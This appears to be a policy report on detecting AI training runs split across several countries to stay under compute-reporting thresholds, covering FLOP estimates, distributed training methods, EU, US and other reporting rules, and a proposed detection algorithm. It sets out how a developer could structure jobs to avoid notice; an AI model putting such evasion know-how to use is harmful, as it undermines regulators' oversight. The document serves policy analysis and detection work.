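# Sharing regulatory information across borders to detect AI training runs split between countries

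## What is a split training run, and why could every regulator miss it?

A split training run is the training of one AI model in two or more countries, at the same time or one after another. During training, thousands of specialised chips process text or other data in batches, and after each batch the software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The most capable models have generally needed the most computation to train, so some governments have set a reporting threshold, an amount of computation above which a developer must notify an authority or meet further duties.

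The threshold applies to the whole run, but national authorities see only their own territory, and compute providers (the companies that rent out processors in data centres) see only their own buildings. If a run is split across four countries, all four authorities can have accurate figures and still not know that a run of reportable size took place.

Regulators settled on computation partly for practical reasons. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that large runs need buildings, chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide, and that the amount of computation can be expressed as a number. Data and algorithms are not as easy to measure.

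### Counting the operations

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of these from the first update of the model to the last. NVIDIA's H100, a chip that many data centres use, performs at most 989 trillion a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. No chip keeps that up for months, because it spends part of its time waiting for data or for other chips, so the calculation includes a utilisation factor, the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve:

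total FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Take 8,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

8,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP

Someone who knows the model better than the hardware can estimate the same quantity with a rule of thumb that multiplies six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The six comes from the operations needed per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections afterwards takes about four more operations.

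A developer can do both calculations, but a compute provider normally has only the data for the hardware-based one. Even so, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Governing Through the Cloud* that billing information and basic technical data would probably let a provider recognise a large training job and estimate its size without reading the customer's code or data.

### One run in four countries

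Suppose a developer rents 8,000 H100s for 100 days in each of countries A, B, C and D, and uses all of them to train one model. The job in each country uses 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, for a total of about 1.1 × 10^26. If all four countries have a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the whole run exceeds it, but each job reaches only about a quarter of it.

Each provider in this example knows its customer, sends an invoice and could correctly work out the size of the job it runs, and nobody has hidden a data centre or lied about a chip. The sites would not stand out either, because 8,000 chips is under 3% of what one of the largest data centres held at the end of 2025. Those held about 300,000 H100-equivalents each, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a survey by a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 appears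 only in the developer's own records, so authorities depend on the developer to report it. Ansari finds the same dependence in the rules and practice of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, none of which has an independent technical means of checking the figure. Compute providers' records do not show the total, because each provider records only its own customers' use of its own machines.

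Whether the run is reportable depends on the chips' utilisation. At 30%, the rate that Epoch AI assumes for a frontier data centre, the four jobs would total 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the reporting threshold. They would reach it at just under 37%. An authority that knew every chip and every date in all four countries would therefore still need a decent estimate of utilisation to tell whether the developer had crossed the threshold. Under the European Union's AI Act, which sets a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, each of the four jobs would exceed the limit on its own.

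Compute structuring means dividing a workload so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. The term comes from banking, where structuring means breaking up a large sum into deposits small enough that none of them triggers a report. In both cases, the total can go unnoticed because no one person adds up the parts. But while there are few innocent reasons to make a long series of deposits just below the reporting limit, a developer can have ordinary reasons to train in several places. Power, cooling and floor space limit what one site can hold, as Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* explains, and Google, Cisco and Marvell are building network equipment to join sites together.

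So a split run is not in itself a violation. The run in the example is lawful if the developer tells the authorities that it is training one model of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP across A, B, C and D, but concealed if the developer says nothing or presents the jobs as four separate projects. The providers' records could be identical in both cases. To find a concealed run, an authority would have to show that the jobs belong together and that no matching report exists, which is harder than showing only that they belong together.

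### Parallel and sequential splits

Nearly every large training run already divides its work among many chips. One standard way is data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a copy of the model, processes a different share of the data and calculates how the parameters should change. The groups then exchange and combine these updates so that all copies continue from the same parameters. In conventional training they do this after every batch, which is the main reason developers put all the chips in one place, connected by links that carry hundreds of gigabits a second.

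The conventional method is far too slow over ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI considered a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, trained over connections with a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second. Each exchange would take about eight days, and the run needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take roughly 5,000 years.

Low-communication training gets around this by making the exchanges rarer and smaller. In DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, each site takes many steps on its own before the sites merge their copies of the model. They can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality, which cuts traffic by a factor of up to 500. Later methods also shrink what the sites send, either by rounding the numbers coarsely or by sending only the largest changes and saving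 the rest for a later round.

Splitting a run makes training less efficient, and the loss grows with the number of sites. In measurements cited by Epoch AI, going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing about a third of the computation. A naive extrapolation to 10,000 sites suggests that a run would need six times as much computation for the same result. If the loss for the example run's four large sites is no worse than for eight, the run would produce a model about as good as one trained at a single site with at least 7 × 10^25 FLOP. This loss does not affect whether the run crosses the threshold, provided the rule counts operations performed and not the quality of the model.

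All of this concerns a run split in parallel, where the sites work at the same time and keep exchanging updates. A run can also be split in sequence, which is technically much simpler. The developer trains the model for a while in country A, saves a copy, called a checkpoint, and continues from it in country B. Saving and resuming is routine in any big run because hardware fails so often. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, use this figure to show how much conventional training relies on restarts. A sequential split needs no low-communication method, so progress in those methods has little bearing on whether it is feasible.

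With 8,000 chips in each country, the four jobs would take 400 days one after another, instead of 100 days side by side. A developer could still finish sequential jobs in 100 days by using 32,000 chips in each country for 25 days, and the total per country would again be 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Parallel jobs overlap in time and produce recurring traffic between the sites, while sequential jobs have different dates and may share nothing except the transfer of a model at each handover.

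Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the software reinforces the better ones. It requires even less coordination between sites, which don't have to stay synchronized because chips can generate the attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes in this way for its INTELLECT-2 model. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, cautioned in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that this kind of training is still poorly understood. But if it takes up more of the computation, more of each run will be easy to spread across sites.

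### What developers have demonstrated

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two practices that people often confuse in policy debates. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several distant pools of chips. In decentralised training, many contributors supply the chips and no central body is in charge. A developer that split a run among rented data centres to stay under a threshold would be doing distributed training, but most of the published evidence on low-communication methods comes from groups attempting decentralised training.

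The big companies have openly trained models across several data centres for some time. Kryś and colleagues name OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5, though neither company has published the distances involved. The chipmaker NVIDIA reports a test in which it trained its 340-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-4, on about 3,000 chips divided between two data centres some 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96% of the speed it got from one data centre. NVIDIA was measuring its own software, but the result suggests that distance itself is a minor obstacle for an operator with a good link between the sites.

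Academic groups also split training, because they lack big machines of their own. CHTC's *Breaking the GPU Bottleneck* (2026) describes a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the Morgridge Institute for Research that cut its training tasks into small pieces and ran them in spare chip time at 13 sites.

The real test of low-communication training is a run over the ordinary internet. Prime Intellect completed one in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. Contributors supplied up to 112 H100s at 14 nodes on different continents, so this was a split run in the full sense, and it was publicly announced. Each node worked alone for about 38 minutes and then spent seven or eight minutes exchanging updates.

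The largest such run with a published technical report is Covenant-72B, from March 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes up to 20 contributors at a time, most with eight NVIDIA B200 chips, who joined and left freely over a blockchain network. They computed for 20 minutes between exchanges that took 70 seconds each, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1, whose model was one-seventh the size. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on a common test of general knowledge (MMLU), slightly ahead of Meta's conventionally trained LLaMA-2-70B at 65.6%, but was slightly behind it on some other tests. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so this shows that the method works at that scale but is only weak evidence of how it would do at the current frontier.

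In a newer, smaller run, Avraham and colleagues at the company Pluralis Research trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, mostly consumer hardware. Each machine held only part of the model, so no contributor ever had all of it. The run reached 63% of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster.

The table compares these runs with the four-country example. The FLOP figures for the published runs come from the six-times rule. Psyche Consilience is a 40-billion-parameter model from another decentralised project. Its figures are for the stage at which Lidin and colleagues tested it.

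| Run | Year | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Psyche Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| One job in the example | – | – | – | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| All four jobs | – | – | – | 1.1 × 10^26 |

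0G Labs (2026), a rival company, disputes Covenant's top ranking, saying it trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025. This claim is a poor basis for a ranking because it comes from a press release and the number of parameters alone does not determine the size of a run.

### How far this is from the threshold

Covenant-72B used less than a fiftieth of the computation of one job in the example, and about a two-hundredth of 10^26 FLOP. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the biggest decentralised runs used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4.

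Epoch AI also estimated that decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about twentyfold a year, while frontier training was growing about fivefold a year. If both rates held, decentralised runs would catch up with frontier training in five and a half years. Recent growth looks slower, at closer to fivefold a year, since Covenant-72B is eight times the size of INTELLECT-1 and came about fifteen months later. But two runs are too few to establish a trend, and one large project could change the estimate.

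For a reporting rule, though, the relevant comparison is with the legal threshold, which mostly stays fixed while the frontier moves. Starting from Covenant-72B, decentralised runs would reach 10^26 FLOP around the beginning of 2028 if they grew twentyfold a year, and in the middle of 2029 if they grew fivefold a year. Finding the chips may prove harder than linking them. Epoch AI estimates that Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have delivered about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak speed, which is less than one job in the example. A network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin's could go well past 10^26 FLOP.

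These limits apply to groups that have to collect chips from volunteers and small firms, not to a developer that can pay for 32,000 H100s. The four jobs add up to about 77 million chip-hours, which would cost about $150 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The developer's technical problem would be easier than the one Covenant AI solved, because it would be connecting four well-connected sites with uniform hardware instead of a changing group of twenty contributors on commodity internet links. Still, nobody has published a low-communication run at anything like this size, so we can only infer that one would work from smaller runs and from conventional training across several sites.

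Other claims about large split runs are also based on models. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to enlarge single sites before they try this. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) assesses whether developers could conduct frontier-scale training outside registration and monitoring rules. It treats this as a possibility that regulation has to address and recommends countermeasures.

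Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research the governance of computing, think the worry is overstated. Transformer, which reports their view, cites research suggesting that only about a dozen companies own enough capacity for a frontier run, even across several locations. Transformer itself argues that data centres of the necessary size are too big to build in secret and that companies renting out chips know who their large customers are. These points are persuasive against a secret network of data centres, but less so against the four-country example, in which the data centres are known and the customer rents them openly. For that case, Transformer's argument also depends on a government programme through which providers would share information, so that a customer could not spread a run among several companies unnoticed. Kryś and colleagues agree that detection would be difficult without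 such sharing. Neither source describes an existing programme, and one covering providers in four countries would need all four governments to run it.

As of October 2026, no concealed split run is publicly known. Kryś and colleagues say they are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt one. Developers have little motive to hide a run if crossing a threshold only means filling in a form, but they would have more if it brought expensive safety duties or a prohibition. The absence of known cases is only weak evidence that concealed runs are rare, because the authorities that would have to notice them still depend on developers to report their own totals.

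## What do governments already learn about training runs and computing customers?

Governments already require reports on large AI models and on the chips used to train them, but from different companies and for different reasons. AI safety laws require developers to report on their models, while export controls require chip suppliers and data-centre operators to report mostly on hardware and on customers from particular countries.

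| Regime | Who reports | What triggers the duty | Recipient | What the data concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer | More than 10^25 FLOP in total, for a model meant for the EU market | European Commission | Model |
| California, SB 53 | Developer | A serious incident involving a model above 10^26 FLOP; for large companies, also regular risk summaries | Office of Emergency Services | Model |
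| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer | A safety incident involving a model above 10^26 FLOP | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Model |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Developer | At least 10^26 FLOP in total | Ministry of Science and ICT | Model |
| China, generative AI measures | Company offering the service | A public service able to influence opinion, whatever its computation | Cyberspace Administration | Service and model |
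| US remote-access rule, licences | Chip supplier or data-centre operator | Computing power above a set level for companies tied to China and other listed countries | Commerce Department | Customer and hardware |
| US remote-access rule, monthly reports | Chip supplier | Advanced chips for US-owned recipients in five countries | Commerce Department | Hardware |
| Malaysia, chip permits | Exporter | Export or transit of advanced US AI chips | Trade ministry | Hardware |

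None of these duties produces a job record. A job record lists a workload's customer, chips, dates and data traffic, which a compute provider can note without reading the workload.

### What developers report

Of the laws in the table, the European Union's AI Act most directly addresses the size of a training run. It places the duty to notify on the "provider". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this is the company that develops a model, or has another company develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A compute provider that only rents out the chips has no such duty.

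The threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to the cumulative computation behind a model. Under Recital 111 of the Act, this includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, if they are intended to improve the model before its release. The location of the machines does not affect the total. For the run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in countries A, B, C and D, the developer would therefore have to notify the Commission of one model at eleven times the threshold.

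The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, according to the text of the Act as of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The period starts when the model reaches the threshold or when it becomes known that it will. The second date is included because large runs take a lot of planning and developers allocate the computing power in advance, according to *Recital 112*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The example run performs about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP a day and would pass the 10^25 threshold on its tenth day. If the developer ran the jobs one after another, still with 8,000 chips in each country, it would pass the threshold on the 37th day, before leaving country A. But a developer that has booked the chips for the whole run should know before the first day that it will pass the threshold, so the Commission could hear of the run before it begins.

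The notification must give the estimated computation and the method used to estimate it, including any approximations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (GPAI means general-purpose AI). The European Commission's guidelines (2025) include an annex on training compute. A developer can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument.

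Many developers below the threshold must keep records too. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers of such models must document the computing resources and energy they used and provide these records to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. Among the decentralised runs, Covenant-72B took more than 10^23 FLOP and INTELLECT-1 took less. But free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they count as posing systemic risk.

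In a sequential split, one company may also continue training a model that another company began. The European Commission expects a company that modifies someone else's model to take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Even then, the company need only document its own changes and new training data. The Commission wrote this rule with ordinary fine-tuning in mind, to spare small firms paperwork, and its guidelines are not legally binding.

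The Act's main limitation for detecting split runs is that its duties depend on where the developer offers the model. A foreign company that trains a model in four countries outside the EU must notify the Commission if it wants to sell the model in Europe, but a company that trains in European data centres need not if it never places the model on the EU market. The Commission interprets "placing on the market" to include some models that a company uses only internally, such as those essential to a service for others. Still, the notifications do not provide a register of large computing jobs on EU territory.

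California and New York both set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a split run counts as one here as well. But the threshold mainly determines which developers have duties. These developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers do not have to notify the state merely because a run has crossed 10^26 FLOP. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

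South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also bases its threshold on cumulative computation. Companies whose systems exceed it must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI instead apply to companies that offer the public a service capable of influencing opinion. These companies must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms, regardless of how much computation was used to train the model. A very large training run for internal research may therefore not require a filing.

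### When the developer does not report

A split run is therefore not much of a problem for these laws if the developer is honest. Where a law sets a threshold on the model's total computation, the developer adds up the computation from every country, and a second government's records would not change the total. Governments would need to exchange records to find developers that don't report or that report too low a figure.

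If the European Commission becomes aware of a model with systemic risk that the developer has not notified it about, it can already designate the model as one with systemic risk. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers that ignore their duties. But the Act doesn't give it a regular supply of data from compute providers that would alert it to a hidden run. The AI Office can't request a developer's documentation until it knows there is a developer to ask. It might learn that from a model's public release, but by then the run is over.

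Developer reports would still help detect the others. An authority that has linked several jobs has to check whether anyone has declared them, and the notifications are the obvious place to look. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. This list would be a poorer check than the notifications because it would leave out any model whose developer had persuaded the Commission that it poses no systemic risk. An authority that searched only the list could mistake a properly notified model for an undeclared one.

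Compute providers' records would not depend on what the developer reports, but each provider knows only about its own part of a run. If the developer of the example run reported nothing, one authority would need the figures from all four providers, and a reason to add them up, to detect the run. A reporting duty for compute providers in one country would be enough to detect a run within that country, but it would miss three-quarters of the example run.

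### The American plan for reports from cloud companies

The United States came close to requiring reports from both AI developers and owners of computing clusters. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Owners of very large computing clusters were to report their locations and computing power.

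The order defined a cluster as machines in a single data centre, connected by fast links, with a peak capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. In 16-bit arithmetic, that is roughly 100,000 H100s. The four sites in the example, with 8,000 chips each, would have fallen well short of that even combined. The cluster reports would have shown the government where the largest single sites were, on the assumption, reasonable in 2023, that the largest runs would take place there.

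A second measure, which the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. These are called know-your-customer checks, a term from banking. The companies would also have had to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model that could assist malicious cyber activity. None of the duties in the table requires a compute provider to report on a particular job.

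President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then, a year after publishing its customer-identification proposal, the department had still not finalized it. The proposal's general identity checks had a separate legal basis, an order from January 2021, but the part about AI training depended on the revoked order.

Even with both measures in force, the government would have had only partial information about the example run. The cloud proposal covered US companies and their resellers, so a local provider in country C would not have had to report. It also covered only foreign customers, so it would not have applied to an American developer. A US agency might have received two or three of the four job reports without knowing how many were missing.

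### The US rule on remote access to chips

In November 2026 the United States again addressed who rents computing power, this time through export law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. The rule took effect on 19 November and is open for comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It replaces most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide chip licensing system that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

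BIS (2026) said its aim was to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them elsewhere. Companies in Southeast Asia built data centres to meet this demand, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips (National Law Review, 2026). BIS itself had concluded in 2009 that offering computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

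The rule is an export control. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to computing power above a set level. Here and below, "restricted companies" are those with their own headquarters, or their ultimate parent's, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, BIS's list of countries under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, among them China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. BIS does not ask how many operations a training run has used, when it began or what model it produced.

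#### What 12 million TPP means

The level is 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP stands for total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed that takes into account how precise its arithmetic is:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length

The formula includes a factor of two because a multiply-accumulate operation, which is one multiplication followed by one addition, counts as two floating-point operations. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion floating-point operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group. BIS published no conversion from aggregate TPP to chip counts, but the National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or 334 of NVIDIA's newer B200s exceed an aggregate TPP of 12 million.

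TPP measures capacity, while the thresholds in the AI safety laws are set in total operations, so converting between them depends on running time and utilisation. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would need about 386 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The US level is low compared with the thresholds for training runs, and many customers above it will never train anything those laws cover.

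Each site in the example has a capacity of about 127 million TPP, more than ten times the US level. If the developer were a restricted company, the rule would apply to each of the four sites separately, as long as all were outside the United States. If the developer were headquartered in Canada, for example, and no restricted company was behind the work, this provision would not require a licence for the same chips running the same job.

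The National Law Review explains that the provision also leaves out data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. If a restricted company trained a model partly in the United States and partly abroad, the rule would cover only the foreign part.

#### Linked data centres and separate customers

The 2023 order covered only single sites, but the new rule requires suppliers and operators to count the access that restricted companies have at one data centre or across "linked data centers". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes these as facilities whose physical or digital connections let them operate together, sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. A cloud company's own data centres fit this description well if it moves customers' work between them.

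It is less clear whether the description fits a split run. Suppose the four providers in the example are unrelated companies, and their sites are connected only by traffic from the customer's training software. The sites work together on one model, but the providers don't share resources or balance workloads with each other. A sequential split fits even less well, since the sites may have nothing in common except a model that moves from one to the next. If BIS did treat such sites as linked, each provider would have to know what its customer was renting from competitors abroad. The rule requires operators to look across their own networks but gives them no way to learn about other operators' networks.

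According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule also does not make clear whether operators must add separate customers together. If two unrelated restricted companies each rent 400 H100s in the same data centre, each has access to 6.3 million TPP, and together they have 12.7 million. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes BIS as counting the access that companies within the rule's scope receive at one or more linked sites. The plural "companies" could mean a combined total. Combining them would make sense for an export control, which is concerned with how much American computing power restricted companies get overall, but the total would not show an authority whether the two companies were training the same model.

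#### Checking the customer's customers

The rule does more to identify who is behind a rental. BIS expects a chip supplier to obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information or cannot do so, BIS presumes the supplier knew of a restricted use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. "Knowledge" in US export law already includes awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out.

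Under the rule's preamble, these checks also cover a customer that is not itself restricted but trains models for a restricted company, provides models to one, or is "participating in the training" of a model on such a company's behalf. This last case could include a contractor that does one part of a split run. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that data centres may have to amend their contracts to get the necessary information, and that their customers may have to do the same with their own customers.

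The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre installs the chips lawfully and later starts giving restricted companies access above the level, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, for which the operator needs a licence. Operators that provided such access before the rule must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Licence reviews are case by case. An exception covers systems that only rank or recommend commercial products and content, but anyone relying on the exception must tell BIS.

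BIS had tried customer checks on a smaller scale before. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on chip exports to China required recipients, as a licence condition, to screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. The November rule applies such checks worldwide, including to data centres whose operators did not deal with BIS when they bought their chips.

#### Monthly reports on hardware

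The only routine reporting in the rule concerns hardware. Shipments of advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now require a licence, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. In that case, the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. According to a second article in the National Law Review (2026), the report covers the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the export classification, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. It is due on the first business day of the following month.

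If an American cloud company installed 8,000 H100s in Malaysia, BIS would learn of them from a shipment report within weeks. It could then work out the site's computing capacity, which puts an upper limit on any job there. But BIS could not tell from the report which developer later rented the chips, or whether they were used to train one large model or to serve thousands of small customers.

#### How secure the rule is

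The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it explicit authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale reads this support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law, and doubts that existing law covers everything in the rule. BIS also claims that a 2023 rule already prohibited rentals in which a restricted company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about past deployments contestable. If a court or a later administration narrowed the rule, the customer checks could end, as the 2023 reporting duties did when the order behind them ended.

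### Who else sees the records

In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that companies need a permit to export or tranship high-performance AI chips of US origin, or to move them through the country, and must notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. The rule covers only chips leaving Malaysia, so the government does not learn from it who rents the chips in Malaysian data centres or what they use them for.

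Under every duty in the table, the information goes to a recipient in the same jurisdiction. The EU is the only one of these jurisdictions that spans several countries. A developer that splits a run between, for example, France, Spain and Finland sends one notification to the Commission, and a national authority that needs more information can ask the AI Office to request it from the developer. The member states therefore don't have to exchange notifications for the run to count as one. This arrangement relies on a common regulator, so countries without shared institutions could not easily copy it.

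Outside the EU, a report to one government is not automatically shared with another. According to the National Law Review, BIS considers how well each of the five countries coordinates with it on export enforcement when reviewing a licence application, so it expects some contact between authorities. That coordination could range from a joint inspection to a shared list of suspect companies, but it is not the same as a standing exchange of customer or job records. The reporting rules do not show what officials pass to foreign colleagues in individual investigations, and confidentiality provisions limit what they may disclose.

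Under the US rule, companies now pass some customer information across borders. A data centre in country A answers its chip supplier's questions about its customers, and the supplier must be able to give those answers to BIS. If the operators in B, C and D buy from the same supplier, that company could hold information on customer checks from all four countries. BIS could ask for it, but the US rule would give no such right to the authorities in the four countries where the chips are running.

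## Which records would show that separate jobs belong to one run?

To count the jobs in countries A, B, C and D as one run, an authority has to know who was behind each job, how large it was, when it ran and whether the sites exchanged data. Seven fields in a job record would cover this.

| Field | What it helps establish | Do providers hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Verified customer | Whether one company rented several jobs | Mostly: name, billing address, payment details |
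| Beneficial owner | Whether customers with different names have the same owner | Not among the data they commonly collect |
| Chip type and number | How fast the job could run | Yes, for billing |
| Start and end | Whether jobs overlapped or followed one another | Yes, for billing |
| Estimated FLOP | How much the job adds to a total | They can calculate it from billing data |
| Volume of outside traffic | Whether the site could have exchanged updates with others | Yes, they meter it and sometimes bill for it |
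| Counterpart of outside traffic | Which other site took part | They can observe it on their own networks |

The last column mostly follows Heim and colleagues, who studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that customers can hardly alter the billing data on chips and hours but can falsify much of the information about themselves. Providers therefore have good evidence of a job's size but weaker evidence of whose job it is, and linking jobs depends heavily on identifying the customer.

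A provider with only billing data has to assume a utilisation rate to estimate a job's FLOP. Some providers also measure how busy the chips were, which could settle whether a run as close to the threshold as the example is reportable. Either way, the result is an upper limit for any single run, since the customer may have used the chips to train several small models or to serve a finished one. The customer's code and data would show what the chips were used for, but providers don't normally look at either.

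### Flagging jobs and adding them up

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose combining such records with two algorithms, one that sorts individual jobs and one that adds them up.

The first works like this:

1. The provider asks the customer what the job is for. If the customer declares it as training, it counts as training.
2. Otherwise, the provider compares three figures with fixed limits: the job's total operations, its operations per second, and the bandwidth between the machines in the cluster.
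3. A job that reaches all three limits counts as "training". If it reaches one or two, it counts as "potentially training", and if it reaches none, as "non-training".

Seferis and Fist suggest setting the first limit at 10^24 FLOP for a legal threshold of 10^26. They would rather flag a harmless job than miss a training run. They also argue that a customer trying to disguise training can add other activity to the job but cannot remove the operations that training needs, so a large enough job gets flagged whatever it looks like.

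The second algorithm takes one customer at a time, with all of its flagged jobs, including those it has booked but not yet started. It repeats the following steps for every time interval between the start of the customer's first job and the end of its last:

1. Find jobs that follow one another, add up their operations, and divide the total by their combined duration. If the total reaches the legal threshold, or the rate reaches a limit R, mark the customer for inspection.
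2. Find jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a certain amount of data, D. Add them up and apply the same two tests.
3. Combine the sequential and parallel jobs and test again.

The limit R is meant to catch developers who train slowly or in many stages. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that a developer staying below it would need three or four years to train a frontier model. They assume that developers want to finish within about 18 months, and they consider a delay of three years or more safe enough because the state of the art will have moved on by then.

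The method also assumes that fewer than ten providers can run frontier training, and that providers can record the necessary figures, can identify their customers, and report large jobs to each other or to a central body. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that this reporting is only partly in place and that the main obstacle to it is political. For a run split between countries, the reporting assumption matters most, because the second algorithm can only add up jobs it has records of.

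The assumption about the number of providers is also weaker than it looks, because it concerns companies that can host an entire frontier run, while a split run needs only companies that can host one part. More providers can supply 8,000 H100s than can supply 32,000. Seferis and Fist say the precise number isn't important, but each additional provider is another company that has to report.

Their paper argues that detection is feasible. They work through the possible cases and explain why the algorithms should catch each one, but they report no field test, no trial on a provider's records and no error rates. They also point out that public datasets of cloud workloads are not representative of frontier training, so there is little data to test the method on.

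### The four-country example

Suppose first that each authority has only its own country's records. The first algorithm would classify all four jobs as training, because each used 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, 27 times the limit of 10^24, on fast chips with fast links between them. Under the second algorithm, each job would pass the test on total operations, because it reaches only about a quarter of the legal threshold.

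Under the rate test, by contrast, all four authorities would mark the customer for inspection without seeing any foreign records. To spread 10^26 FLOP over three or four years, a developer would have to stay below roughly 10^18 operations a second, which 2,000 to 2,700 H100s can deliver at 40% utilisation. Each site in the example runs at three to four times that rate.

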